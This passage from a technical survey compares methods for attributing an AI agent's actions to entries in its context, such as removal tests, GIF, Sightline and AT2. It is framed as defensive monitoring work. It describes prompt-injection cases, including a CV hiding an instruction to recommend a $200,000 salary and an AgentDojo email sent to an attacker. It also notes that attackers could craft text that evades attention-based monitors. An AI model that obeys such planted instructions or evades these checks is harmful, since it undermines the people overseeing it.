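The theory applies to a random model if the random number that picks the output is one of the variables. Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and approves if the number is below the probability of approval. With at least one copy of the rule, the agent approves on any number below 0.99, but with neither copy, it approves only on a number below 0.20. In about 20% of approved runs, the number is below 0.20, so the agent would have approved without either copy. In the other 80%, the two copies together caused the approval.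 If the software recorded the number, an auditor could tell which kind of run this was. Otherwise, the auditor can report only the percentages.

Actual causation also distinguishes joint causes from backups. An ordinary program might read its entries in order, approve the refund at the first rule that permits it, and never open the rest. The first copy of the rule then caused the approval, and the second was only a backup. But removing entries gives the same results for this program as for one that always consults both copies. Halpern and Pearl's theory separates the two cases with a variable for whether the program opened the second copy. If the analyst holds that variable at "no" and removes the first copy, the approval disappears.

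Nobody has established which internal quantities in a language model would correspond to that variable. Removal tests can therefore show that the two copies together made the approval likely, but not whether the model relied on one copy, the other or both.

### The cost of testing groups

Five entries form 31 groups to remove, and 20 entries form more than a million. Testing only pairs takes 10 removals for five entries and 190 for 20, but it misses a rule stored in three entries, because removing any two leaves the third in place. Each action under investigation needs its own scores, and *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) notes that the work required also grows with the length of the run.

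Sampling reduces the cost of Shapley values. Yang and colleagues draw random orders instead of going through them all, and prove that with L orders and K entries

> Pr(any estimate is off by ε or more) ≤ 2K · exp(−Lε² / 2)

This formula requires about 1,060 orders to keep all five estimates within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Yang and colleagues used 16, which is too few for it to guarantee any accuracy. They could have computed the exact values without sampling, because five entries have only 32 possible subsets. Sampling is more useful with larger sets. For 20 entries at the same accuracy, it takes at most about 27,000 evaluations instead of about a million. The guarantee doesn't cover the model's own variation, and *Dual-Grained Agent Memory and Shapley Context Attribution for Multimodal Agentic Learner* (2026) lists as a limitation that identical calls can return different rewards.

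Grouping entries with similar wording and removing each group together requires fewer tests. This would find the two copies of the refund rule in one test. It would miss entries that support the same action for different reasons, such as the rule and a manager's message approving this customer's request.

### Changing an action without guiding it

An entry can pass a removal test because it affects an agent's actions, yet not reliably lead the agent to the right one. Zhang and colleagues built pairs of histories that left a simulated robot in the same situation, with the same camera image and instructions. The robot could tell which tray the block had come from only by using its memory. Changing the memory changed the robot's movements in all 64 pairs, but the robot chose the correct tray only 73% of the time. It chose correctly with both memories under all three random seeds in only 20 of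 the 64 pairs. The same control system had succeeded in all 20 ordinary trials of this task.

In a second task, the robot had to swap two blocks among three trays. Changing its memory changed its movements in all 24 pairs but never its choice of tray, so in every pair, one of the two memories led to the wrong tray. A test would therefore find influence in every pair if it compared exact movements, but in none if it compared choices of tray. The problem also appeared on a physical robot, which put the block in the wrong tray in five of its nine completed returns.

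For the refund agent too, removing the shipping address might change the wording of the message to the customer but not the decision, so an auditor who wants to explain the payment should score only the decision. Even then, the refund log scores 0.02 because it makes approval slightly more likely, and it would probably also make approval more likely for a customer who was not entitled to a refund. To find out whether an entry helped the agent decide correctly, the auditor has to know the right decision and also run the test on cases where the right decision is different.

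## Sensitivity: how much a small change in the input moves the output

A less drastic test than removing an entry is to change it slightly and measure how far the output moves. A program can run this test on a single recorded call, without choosing replacement text or rerunning the agent. The most developed version, GIF (Geometric Information Flow), gives its result in bits, following a branch of computer security called quantitative information flow.

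### Measuring a flow in bits

Noninterference and taint labels give yes-or-no answers. Taint tracking often shows only whether leakage is possible, as *Quantifying Information Leakage in Finite Order Deterministic Programs* (2010) points out. Quantitative information flow measures how much an output reveals about an input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes this as a remedy for label creep. Each label on an output would come with a number for how much the output reveals about the input that the label refers to.

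The usual measure is mutual information:

> I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here X is the input, Y is the output, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains after seeing Y. Suppose half of all accounts carry a fraud flag, and the refund agent refuses exactly when the fraud note records one. An observer starts with one bit of uncertainty about the note, as with a fair coin, and has none after seeing the decision, so one bit has flowed from the note to the decision. If the agent approved every request, the flow would be zero.

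Most flows lie in between. If the refund log is present in half of runs and raises the chance of approval from 0.97 to 0.99, the decision carries about 0.004 bits of information on whether the log was present. If a single copy of the refund rule, also present in half of runs, raises the chance from 0.20 to 0.99, the decision carries 0.57 bits on whether the rule was present.

These figures depend on how common each version of the input is. If only one account in a hundred carries a flag, the fraud note's flow falls to 0.08 bits, even though the note still determines every decision. *Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) treats noninterference as the special case in which the flow is zero, which has to hold however common each version is.

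Mutual information, which GIF uses, is also an average, so it can hide a serious leak. Suppose one program reveals a random 16-bit password in full one time in eight and otherwise reveals nothing, while another always reveals two of the 16 bits. Both leak two bits on average, but an attacker with one guess succeeds about one time in eight against the first program and one time in 16,384 against the second. For attacks like this, *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) recommends min-entropy leakage, a measure based on the chance of guessing correctly.

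### Slopes and Fisher information

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. A program can change these numbers by arbitrarily small amounts, which is impossible with the words themselves. A gradient lists how fast one output quantity changes as each number changes. If there are several output quantities, the table of all these rates is called a Jacobian.

A gradient can show how an entry affects the score of one particular token. Fisher information covers the whole probability distribution by measuring how easily someone could distinguish the new distribution from the old one after a small change. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, explain why this calls for more than an ordinary slope. The standard measure of difference between two distributions, the KL divergence, is zero when nothing has changed and can never be negative.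 Its slope at that point is therefore also zero, and the first visible effect grows with the square of the change. For an agent that can only approve or refuse, the effect is

> KL divergence ≈ ½ · p(1 − p) · s² · u²

where p is the probability of approval, u is the size of the change, and s is the slope of the logit, the logarithm of the odds. The Fisher information is p(1 − p)s². The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the agent is undecided and 0.0099 when approval is 99% likely, so the same slope counts about 25 times less for the confident agent.

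### How GIF works

*GIF*, by Adam Štorek and colleagues at Columbia University, applies these ideas to a model call in five steps:

1. Choose an entry in a recorded call and one token of the output.
2. Consider adding random noise U to the entry's embeddings, with variance τ in each number, and leaving everything else unchanged.
3. Define the flow as I(U; Y), where Y is the next token. The flow is large if the token would reveal a lot about the noise. Calculating it exactly would mean averaging the model's output over all possible noise.
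4. Approximate the model near its actual input by straight lines. The Jacobian J turns a small change in the entry into a change in the model's final internal state, and a matrix W turns that into changes in the token scores. The Fisher matrix F weights those changes by their effect on the probabilities. Together they give M = JᵀWᵀFWJ.
5. Replace the model with a simpler random channel that responds to small changes in the same way. Its mutual information has an exact formula:

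> GIF = ½ log det(I + τM) = ½ Σ log(1 + τλᵢ)

Here, I is the identity matrix and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of M, which measure how strongly the output responds to changes in different directions. Logarithms in base 2 give the answer in bits. If the output responds in only one direction, with τλ = 3, the score is ½ log₂ 4, or one bit.

In the paper's main example, a hiring agent reads a CV with a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. GIF attributes 82 bits of flow to the instruction, 27 to the employer's hiring criteria and 16 to the remaining text. The number of bits depends on τ, which the user chooses, so the ranking of the entries is more informative than the amounts.

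Štorek and colleagues prove that the score is "locally sound":

> I(U; Y) ≤ GIF + o(τ) as τ → 0

The term o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. The flow generally shrinks in proportion to τ, so for small enough noise the score can't miss a meaningful share of it. The proof has been checked in Lean. The theorem gives no threshold for how small the noise must be, so the score can be too low at any particular noise level.

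Computing M exactly takes one backward pass through the model for each number in its internal state, or 5,376 passes for Gemma 4 31B. The program instead uses random probes to estimate the sum of the eigenvalues. Half of τ times this sum is never below the log-determinant score, so only sampling error can make the substitute too low. The formula for the number of probes gives 181 to keep the estimate within 10% of the true sum with 95% confidence. Ranking the input tokens takes far less computation than scoring them accurately. In a test on 150 output tokens, the estimate that used the least computation ranked the input tokens almost as the exact calculation did (rank correlation 0.957), whereas the scores from the one that used the most were still off by about 36%.

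### GIF's own experiments

Štorek and colleagues recorded runs of six open-weight models on three benchmarks. AgentDojo and MSB contain prompt injections, and AgentDAM tests whether web agents reveal private information. For each tool call, GIF ranked the input tokens, and the researchers counted how many of the top 50 belonged to the injected or private text. They then tested whether this share separated runs with a violation from runs without one. The table shows the chance that a random run with a violation scores higher than a random run without one, where 0.5 is guesswork:

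| Benchmark | GIF | Gradient of the chosen token's score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| MSB | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| AgentDAM | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

GIF did much better than the attention method from RTBAS, but had almost no advantage over the simple gradient, which doesn't use Fisher information. When the researchers counted fewer top tokens, GIF's average lead over the gradient was never more than 0.03. Sensitivity was therefore useful in these tests, but weighting it by the whole distribution added little.

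The experiment can't check the scores directly because the benchmarks don't record what influenced each call. It does show that planted text ranks higher when an attack works, as it should if the scores measure influence. Liu and colleagues checked a related score more directly. They blanked out the highest-ranked tokens in ordinary passages and translations and measured how much less likely the correct next token became. The drop was three to seven times as large as when they blanked out random tokens. Small changes can therefore predict the effects of large ones, at least in ordinary text.

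In a second experiment, GIF selected up to three passages for each action, and a judge model used them to decide whether to allow the action. The judges' scores were 0.97 to 1.22 times what they were when the judges read the whole run. With one passage per action, the judges used 27% to 37% as many tokens on the two injection benchmarks. The smallest judge, Qwen 3 8B, improved most, probably because it no longer had to find a few important words among thousands of harmless ones.

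The scores can also come from a different model than the one that acted. On AgentDojo, Štorek and colleagues used a model with 0.6 billion parameters to analyze runs by models with 32 billion and 120 billion. No measure of detection quality changed by more than 0.9 percentage points. This is useful for closed models, whose gradients outsiders can't compute. But the small model didn't choose the actions, so its scores may largely reflect how the texts relate to each other rather than what happened inside the model that acted.

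### Why the signal fades when the model is confident

A probability can't rise above 1, so it flattens out as it gets close. With two possible tokens, the slope of the chosen token's log-probability is

> d(log p)/du = (1 − p) · s

The logit slope s may be large, but 1 − p multiplies it and approaches zero as the model becomes certain. Fisher information contains the same factor, in p(1 − p)s². *Sightline* extends the result to any number of tokens, where J now stands for the Jacobian from the entry's embeddings to the token scores:

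> size of the gradient of log p ≤ √2 · (1 − p) · ‖J‖
>
> sum of the eigenvalues of M ≤ 2 · (1 − p_max) · ‖J‖²

The first line uses the largest factor by which J can stretch a vector. The second uses the sum of J's squared entries, and p_max in that line is the probability of the most likely token. Both signals approach zero as p_max approaches 1, unless J grows fast enough to compensate.

The signals can vanish even when the entry decides the output. *Sightline* gives an example with two tokens whose logit is βu, where the input u is currently 1. Reversing the input to −1 swaps the two probabilities:

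| Slope β | Probability of the chosen token | Gradient of its log-probability | Its probability after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.033 | 0.007 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.00000004 | 0.000000002 |

With a slope of 20, reversing the input flips the output almost every time, yet the gradient is only about 4 in 100 million and the Fisher information about 8 in 10 million. Both measures shrink as the input's control over the choice gets stronger.

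The same example shows how much local soundness depends on small noise. With τ = 1, the noise makes the input negative in about 16% of cases, so the token carries roughly 0.6 bits of information about the noise, but GIF's formula gives less than a millionth of a bit. The theorem still holds because it covers only the limit as τ approaches zero.

The flow can be large even when the output is confident. An agent can be nearly certain both when it refuses flagged accounts and when it approves clean ones, and the fraud note still conveys a full bit if half the accounts are flagged. The flow almost disappears only when the test is limited to tiny changes to the note the agent actually received.

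This matters for agents because many of their actions are short choices, such as approving a request or naming a tool, and clear instructions often leave little doubt about the answer. *Sightline* studied Qwen3-8B outputs for prompts from open-source programs, and in about one in five, the model left less than 1% of the probability to other tokens. In longer outputs, the wording of an explanation may be uncertain even when the decision is not. If a program adds up scores over the whole output, an entry that affects the wording can outrank the entry that determined the decision.

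### Small changes in one run, all changes in all runs

Noninterference covers every change to an entry in every run, while GIF's guarantee covers only very small changes in a single run. The focus on a single run suits an auditor who wants to explain one payment, but the changes that matter to an auditor are usually large. Changing "not flagged" to "flagged" replaces words, which makes the embeddings jump, and the noise that GIF considers may not correspond to any text.

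Unlike a proof of noninterference, a low score therefore can't show that an entry had no influence. Štorek and colleagues describe a run in which an agent rewrote private notes as a public comment without mentioning the user's home address. GIF gave the address a score of zero, and they present this as showing that GIF can certify that there was no flow. The two-token example shows why a local score can't certify this. The address may well have had no effect, but establishing that requires trying different addresses or leaving the address out.

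### The rule that makes approval 99% likely

Suppose the refund agent has only one copy of the rule, which raises the chance of approval from 0.20 to 0.99. The logit rises by about 6. If it rises evenly as the rule goes from absent to fully present, the slope of the log-probability when the rule is fully present is (1 − 0.99) × 6, or 0.06. Using this slope to estimate the effect of removing the rule gives a drop of 0.06 in the log-probability, but the actual drop is 1.6, about 27 times as large.

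The order of the entries is still right. By the same calculation, the refund log has a slope of about 0.011, well below the rule's, and the address has a slope of zero. The fraud note probably scores close to zero too, since slightly altering a note that records no flag doesn't create one. GIF could then score the fraud note about the same as the irrelevant address, even though a recorded flag would reverse the decision.

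With both copies of the rule present, weakening one slightly may change nothing. Testing the copies together works for removal but doesn't help here, because the sum of the eigenvalues for a group of entries equals the total of its members' sums. If each copy scores zero alone, the pair also scores zero.

### Replies open to GIF's developers

A possible defense of GIF is that it uses rankings, which confidence hardly affects. At any one output token, the Fisher matrix is the same for every entry. When there are only two possible outputs, p(1 − p) multiplies all the scores equally, so it doesn't change their order. Liu and colleagues use a score that leaves out the corresponding factor, so confidence alone doesn't shrink it. The simple gradient in GIF's experiments also lacks the factor, and it did almost as well as GIF.

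This is a good reply for an auditor who wants to know which passage to read first, but it doesn't help a program that must decide whether an entry's influence is small enough to drop its label. The program needs a score that means the same thing in every call, and a ranking always puts something first, even if none of the entries mattered. *Sightline* compared eight methods by scoring entries across many calls, and the need for comparable scores may explain why GIF did worst on confident outputs. Removing the factor would make scores from confident and uncertain calls easier to compare, but it would not help with duplicates or with the fraud note, where a small change may barely move the logit itself.

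They can also reply that they promised only local soundness, and that most attribution methods don't offer even a local guarantee. Removal tests depend on the replacement text, while GIF applies the same kind of noise to every entry and can score thousands of tokens from one recorded call. A high score shows that the output's probabilities would respond to a slight change in the entry. In one AgentDojo run, an injected instruction told the agent to send the text of a certain email to an attacker's address. The agent wrote to that address but sent different text, so the benchmark counted the attack as a failure. GIF attributed 31% of the flow into the recipient's address to the injected text, which drew attention to an attack that had partly worked.

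## Attention: what the model read and what it used

Attention weights record how much each token drew on the ones before it. Unlike gradients, they don't shrink when a model is confident, because the model computes them before it computes the probabilities of the next token. *Sightline*, published in November 2026, describes a tool of the same name that uses attention weights to estimate which inputs an output used. The paper also proves that the weights alone can't establish this.

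### How information moves between tokens

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates the lists layer by layer. Most operations in a layer change one token's list without using the others. Attention is the only operation that carries information from one token to another, and in models that generate text it carries information only forward, from earlier tokens to later ones. Each layer has several attention heads. For a token t and each token s up to that point, a head computes

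> aₜₛ = softmax(qₜ · kₛ / √d)
>
> oₜ = W_O · Σ aₜₛ vₛ

Here the query qₜ is a list of numbers calculated from token t, the key kₛ and value vₛ are lists calculated from token s, and d is the length of each list. The softmax turns the matches between the query and the keys into positive weights that add up to 1. The head averages the values using these weights, and the matrix W_O converts the average into the head's output. If a head in the refund agent gives the rule's tokens a total weight of 0.6 and the address's tokens 0.3, then 60% of the average comes from the rule and 30% from the address.

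An entry's reading is the total attention weight that later tokens give it. An entry with a high reading is attended to, the third of the five states in the opening section. Whether it reaches the fourth state, used in the output, depends on what the model then does with the entry's values.

### RTBAS and AT2

Zhong and colleagues built a version of RTBAS that uses attention instead of a judge model. A small open model processes the agent's context together with a draft of the next output. For each input token, the program multiplies every attention weight by the gradient of the output's loss with respect to that weight, then adds up the absolute values of the results. This score estimates how much less likely the output would be without the token. A small neural network uses the scores for each part of the context to predict whether the output depends on that part.

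This network was right in 81% of held-out cases from AgentDojo. In tests with private data, it found exactly the right categories of data for 57% of tool calls. Assuming that every call used every category scored about the same, and the judge model scored 70%. Because the attention score contains a gradient, it also shrinks when the model is confident.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoid gradients with a method called AT2. They note that earlier research found attention unreliable as an explanation. For example, Jain and Wallace (2019) reported that attention weights often disagreed with gradients, and that large changes to the weights could leave the output almost the same. Later studies that averaged the weights over all heads got good results for some models and poor ones for others.

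AT2 gives each head its own coefficient instead:

> score(entry) = Σ θₕ · (average reading of the entry by head h)

AT2 learns the coefficients θₕ by predicting the effects of removing text. This takes 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each, or about 64,000 passes through the model. Scoring a new output then takes less than half the time of one pass. In one example, a model used an article to answer a question about field goals in a football game. One attention head concentrated on the three distances mentioned in the answer, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated parts of the article. AT2 can learn to rely on heads like the first. Its scores were about as good as those of methods that run many removals for each new output.

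### No attention route, no first-order flow

To find out how much a head can pass on, *Sightline* differentiates the head's output at token t with respect to its input at an earlier token s:

> ∂oₜ/∂hₛ = aₜₛ · W_O [ W_V + (vₛ − v̄ₜ) qₜᵀ W_K / √d ]

Here hₛ is the head's input at token s, W_V and W_K are the matrices that produce values and keys, and v̄ₜ is the weighted average of the values. The first term in the brackets covers changes in what token s contributes, and the second covers changes in how much attention it receives. The weight aₜₛ multiplies both terms, so if aₜₛ is zero, a tiny change at token s has no effect through that head.

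The paper then connects the heads across layers, much as taint tracking connects one computation to the next. The entry's tokens start with a taint of 1 and all other tokens with 0. At each layer, a token's new taint is

> (its own taint × gain) + Σ (attention weight × gain × taint of an earlier token)

where the sum runs over all earlier tokens and all heads. The gains are limits on how much the layer can amplify a change. The final taint is an upper bound on how far a tiny change to the entry could move the model's internal state at the output. If no chain of attention links the entry to the output, the bound is zero. The same is true of the flow that GIF measures, at least to leading order for small noise, and a Lean proof connects the two results.

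The zero case is rare in practice. A softmax gives every token it covers a positive weight, so almost every delivered entry has some route to the output. Sliding-window layers in some models give distant tokens a weight of exactly zero, but information from those tokens can still reach the output through intermediate tokens. A small weight doesn't guarantee a small effect either, because a large gain can make up for it. A program can use the theorem to decide where to look for influence, but rarely to justify dropping a label.

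### Heavy reading without effect, and the reverse

A head can give an entry nearly all its attention and still pass on nothing from it, for instance if W_O maps the entry's values to zero. Contributions from two heads can also cancel. Suppose head A gives entry 1 a weight of 0.6 and entry 2 a weight of 0.4. Head B attends only to entry 1 and writes −0.6 times what head A would write if it attended only to entry 1. Entry 1's contributions then add up to zero, and only entry 2 affects the output. Both heads still give entry 1 more attention, so a score that always rises with attention would wrongly rank entry 1 above entry 2.

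Working models also attend to things they don't choose. Chen (2026), in *Looking Is Not Picking*, studied 198 cases in which a model picked the wrong tool from a list. The correct tool's description got the most attention in 80% of them, compared with 21% expected by chance. Moving the correct tool to the top of the list fixed only 18% of the failures, whereas artificially raising the attention to its description fixed 91%. The correct description may still have influenced the model by making the right choice more likely, though not the most likely. But guessing the model's choice from its attention would usually have given the wrong answer in these cases.

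The opposite error is more dangerous for a program that drops labels. *Sightline* constructs a head that divides its attention between an entry and a fixed token. The entry's content is a number u, and its match with the query is βu, so its weight is

> a = 1 / (1 + e^(−βu))

With β = 20 and u = −1, the weight is about 2.1 in a billion. If u changes to 1, the weight rises to almost 1 and the output flips. Similarly, a head in the refund agent that responds to fraud flags could barely attend to a note that records none, even though a flag in that note would reverse the decision. This doesn't contradict the routing theorem, which covers only tiny changes.

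In the paper's data, no input that reached the output received so little attention. For Qwen3-8B, each of the 11,746 inputs that reached the output received at least 1% of the attention of at least 11 of the model's 1,152 heads, and half received that much from more than 1,000 heads. This is reassuring for inputs that visibly affect the output. It is weaker evidence about a condition that was never triggered, because someone judging from the output may not count such an input as used.

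### Learning which reads are uses

Sightline predicts whether the values in a prompt template's placeholders reach the output. Placeholders are slots that a program fills with values, such as a user's question or a retrieved document, and each value plays the role of an entry. A value reaches the output if the output visibly reflects its content or a decision derived from it. This notion comes from *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, in which Xu and colleagues grade how much of an input survives. Any trace of the input counts, even a single signal such as a rating of "4" extracted from a product review.

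For a recorded model call, Sightline works in four steps:

1. It runs the model once on the recorded prompt and output, without generating anything new.
2. For each placeholder and head, it records three numbers: the average reading over all output tokens, the highest reading by any one output token, and the placeholder's share of the head's attention to the prompt. The share leaves out the first token, which attracts attention in many heads whatever it contains.
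3. It takes the logarithms of these numbers and combines them into one score with a logistic regression, called the readout.
4. It keeps the placeholder's label if the score reaches a threshold and drops it otherwise.

Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads produce 3,456 numbers per placeholder. The regression learns a coefficient for each from labelled examples. A coefficient can be negative, so heavy reading by some heads can count as evidence that the model did not use the input. The example of the cancelling heads suggests that this should help, and it did. When the researchers required the score to rise with every reading, its AUROC fell from 96.5 to about 92. (AUROC is the chance, in percent, that a random true flow scores above a random non-flow, so 50 is guesswork.)

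In the paper's main example, a model makes a short, confident decision based on a user's query. The prompt also contains a delimiter, which the model reads but doesn't use. The query scores +5.7 and the delimiter −6.7, so a threshold between them keeps the query's label and drops the delimiter's.

### Choosing a miss rate

The theorems can't guarantee that a low score means no flow, so Sightline sets its threshold with a statistical method called conformal calibration. Suppose a developer has labelled calls from 199 projects and wants to miss at most 1% of true flows. The program picks one true flow at random from each project, sorts the 199 scores, and calculates

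> k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ = ⌊0.01 × 200⌋ = 2

Here α is the target miss rate, n is the number of projects, and the brackets mean rounding down. The threshold is the k-th lowest score, in this case the second-lowest. If the lowest scores are −3.1, −2.4 and −1.8, the program drops the labels of inputs that score below −2.4.

A true flow from a new project of the same kind is equally likely to land in any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. The program misses it only if it lands in one of the two lowest, which has a probability of 2/200, or 1%. With fewer than 99 projects, k would be 0 and the program could not drop anything at this target.

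The guarantee holds for any score, even a useless one. A poor score gives some true flows very low values, which lowers the threshold so far that the program can drop hardly any labels. Calibrated methods therefore all miss about the same share of true flows, but the better ones drop more unnecessary labels.

### Comparison with other methods

The researchers trained the readout on an older collection of prompts and tested it on 4,918 placeholders from 2,103 families of open-source projects, where a family is a project and its copies. Four open models answered the prompts: Qwen3-8B, Granite 4.2 3B, Gemma 4 E2B and Nemotron 3 Nano 4B. Three other models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1) then judged whether each input had reached the output. They decided independently, then read one another's reasons for up to three rounds, and the majority view became the reference label. Between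 12% and 14% of the inputs did not reach the output.

The table gives the range of results across the four models. Macro-F1 measures accuracy on true flows and non-flows separately and averages the two. Labelling everything scores only about 47, so a method can't do well that way. The last column shows the share of unnecessary labels each method could drop when calibrated to miss 1% of true flows. "Replacement" swaps the input for an alternative written by a language model, and AttnTrace averages attention over random samples of the context.

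| Method | Macro-F1 | AUROC, duplicated content | AUROC, most confident fifth | Unnecessary labels dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 81.1–86.7 | 99.0–100.0 | 90.9–96.0 | 43.9–65.6% |
| Replacement | 78.7–80.5 | 88.3–91.8 | 87.3–90.1 | 15.0–22.2% |
| Single removal | 75.2–78.8 | 54.0–68.8 | 84.2–88.9 | 13.2–18.9% |
| ContextCite | 76.6–79.1 | 64.9–90.4 | 89.4–90.2 | 14.6–18.8% |
| RTBAS | 72.9–74.1 | 84.2–98.7 | 82.8–88.5 | 14.7–29.4% |
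| AT2 | 71.3–75.9 | 88.2–99.6 | 87.9–89.4 | 1.1–37.7% |
| AttnTrace | 65.2–70.3 | 70.6–95.9 | 78.6–86.3 | 21.8–26.8% |
| GIF, 32 tokens | 59.6–67.8 | 62.6–73.7 | 62.5–75.3 | 0.6–12.1% |

To test duplicates, the researchers added an unrelated passage and two more copies of an input's value to the prompt. Single removal then did not reliably distinguish the input from the unrelated passage, because the other copies remained. AT2 still did well, although it had learned its coefficients from removals. Its scores depend on how strongly the model attends to a passage, and adding copies apparently doesn't weaken that attention much.

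Sightline's lead is largest in the last column, where it dropped 1.6 to 2.6 times as many unnecessary labels as the best alternative for each model. When the researchers calibrated it on the older collection instead, it still dropped 43.8% to 60.1%. One pass through the model took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call, while asking one judge model about one input took about 13 seconds and cost four cents.

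The comparison could favor Sightline because its readout learned from the same kind of labels that the test used. To check this, the researchers gave every other method a readout trained on those labels, along with the lengths of the texts and the number of placeholders. The other methods still scored 3.2 to 23.8 points lower in Macro-F1. Averaging the heads in each layer lowered Sightline's score by 6.6 to 13.7 points. But using only the lengths and the number of placeholders scored about 65, compared with 47 for labelling everything, so an input's use is partly predictable without information about how a model processed it.

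In one test that didn't depend on judged labels, the researchers planted unique names, words, numbers and web addresses in prompts and kept the 476 cases in which the output repeated the planted value exactly. Sightline found all 476, even with the threshold that allows a 1% miss rate, but exact copies are among the easiest flows to find. The fraud note is closer to a harder group of 84 true flows, in which one replacement value left the output unchanged but another changed it. Sightline found 80% of these, compared with 62% for ContextCite and 46% for single removal.

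### Tracking labels in an agent

The researchers also tested the methods on AgentDojo, using 120 steps in which a Qwen3-8B agent called tools while under attack. With a miss target of 5%, Sightline removed half of the label creep. AttnTrace removed 38%, and no other method removed more than 16%. They then applied a policy like the one FIDES uses for consequential calls, and none of the 34 calls that carried out an attack got through.

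With so few attacks, a true failure rate as high as about 8% could have produced no failures. Sightline also ranked inputs less accurately for the agent than for ordinary programs, with an AUROC of 84.7 compared with 93.4 to 96.8. The readout was not trained on agents' tool calls, and the researchers needed labelled agent runs to set the threshold.

### Made-up values and judged labels

The prompts came from real programs, but a language model read the surrounding code and wrote a value for each placeholder. Three of the researchers judged 95 of 100 such values plausible. Substituting values from other models left the label unchanged in 96% to 98% of cases, so the results probably don't depend on which model wrote the values. Still, the values a model invents for a missing document may be tidier and more relevant than what retrieval returns from a cluttered store.

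The labels also depend on judgement. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the three judge models scored 0.76 before they saw one another's reasons. When two of the researchers also labelled 200 cases, agreement among all five was 0.74. That is good agreement for a question like this, but careful judges still sometimes differ, which makes it hard to check a target as precise as a 1% miss rate.

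All four models are small, and the researchers turned off their reasoning mode. An agent that writes out its reasoning first may act on that text instead of the entry, which is a problem for ContextCite too.

### What an average guarantee leaves out

The promised miss rate is an average over projects, so the actual rate can be higher for some kinds of calls. With a 5% miss target on Qwen3-8B, Sightline missed 10.1% of true flows in the most confident fifth of outputs. Agents' short decisions often fall in that group. A developer can calibrate each confidence level separately. When the researchers did this with a 1% target, Sightline still dropped 42.5% to 61.0% of unnecessary labels.

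The average also covers many possible sets of calibration data, so a developer who has only one set may get a miss rate above the target. A stricter threshold gives 90% confidence that the miss rate is on target for that set, and it lowers the share of labels dropped to between 33.7% and 58.0%.

Neither adjustment helps if future calls differ from the labelled ones. Switching between the two collections of prompts tests this only mildly, because both came from public code. A company's agent with a year of notes could differ much more. An attacker is a greater problem. The guarantee depends on new calls resembling the old ones, but an attacker can search for text that affects the agent without receiving much attention. The 34 attacks in the AgentDojo test were not designed to evade Sightline.

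### Hybrid and closed models

The theorem that flow requires reading assumes that only attention moves information between tokens. Hybrid models break this assumption. Only 4 of Nemotron's 42 layers use attention, and 21 are state-space layers, which carry a running summary of the text forward. An entry can make such a layer discard some of the earlier information, which changes the output no matter how little later tokens read the entry. Sightline was least accurate on Nemotron, where its lead over Replacement and ContextCite was not statistically significant.

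Developers can't see the attention weights of closed models, so Sightline has an open model process the recorded prompt and output instead. The researchers tested this by treating each of the four models as closed and having the other three process its calls. Accuracy was between 4.2 points lower and 3.2 points higher than when each model processed its own calls, and only 0.4 points lower on average. The other three models were more accurate on Nemotron's calls than Nemotron itself. The test didn't include any of the large commercial models for which developers would need a stand-in.

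If a different model's attention works equally well, the scores may mostly capture how the output relates to the input as a text. The judges who provided the labels also saw only the texts. Suppose an agent states that Paris is the capital of France and one of its notes contains the same fact. A stand-in model may attend heavily to the note, and a judge may see its content in the answer, even if the agent would have given the same answer from its training. Sightline predicts reach, and an entry can reach the output without making it more likely.

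### Influence that passes through earlier turns

Sightline measures only the direct route from an entry's tokens to the tokens that produce the output. On Qwen3-8B, this route typically carried 71% of the effect of removing an input, and the rest passed through other tokens. In long conversations, the entire effect can pass through other tokens.

*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". Attention is strongest on the message just before this one, which confirms that the booking was cancelled but doesn't mention insurance. The claim came from an earlier message, in which the agent had worked out that the customer was eligible by combining their stated health reason with an insurance record it had looked up.

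Their program follows such chains by repeating the attribution. If a high-scoring message came from the agent, the program traces that message to the earlier ones it drew on, and continues until it reaches something the user or developer wrote. No model wrote the tool results, so the program skips from each result to the call that requested it. On 3,970 statements from simulated service conversations, one round of attribution found 11% to 38% of the original sources, depending on the model, and repeated attribution found 82% to 94%. Listing more sources would also raise these figures, but a measure that penalizes wrong links improved too, by 23 to 44 points with the two strongest attention methods. Language models produced the reference chains, so here too the standard is what a careful reader would infer from the text.

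### Reach in the refund agent

In the refund agent, Sightline would probably keep the labels of both copies of the rule, since extra copies barely affected it in the tests, but it wouldn't show whether the model relied on one copy or both. Sightline may well drop the address, as it did the delimiter, even if some heads read the address heavily. The undelivered warranty note has no tokens in the call, so it receives no attention and gets no score.

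The fraud note is harder because judges can disagree about how the definition of reach applies. The definition includes inputs that determine a decision, so a judge who considers what would have happened if the account had been flagged would say the note reached the output. Another judge might see an approval that doesn't mention fraud and say it didn't. The readout can only learn whichever answer is more common in its labels.

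The refund log makes approval slightly more likely but leaves no visible trace in the output. A tool that perfectly predicted which information reaches the output would therefore drop the log's label, despite the log's influence.

### Irrelevant text that weakens the right answer

Influence without reach can be much larger than in the refund log. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put irrelevant text in front of simple prompts and measured the effect on the right answer. In their main example, adding "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. A longer sentence about computers lowers it by 2.3.

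They tested five models on many such prompts. An unrelated paragraph of about 100 tokens reduced the right answer's lead over the closest alternative in all five, by 0.7 to 1.3 logits on average. A drop of 0.7 halves the odds of the right answer against that alternative. Single sentences had smaller effects, and in Qwen2.5-7B they increased the lead. If the model still answers "Berlin", the output doesn't reflect the text about computers, so by definition the text did not reach the output.

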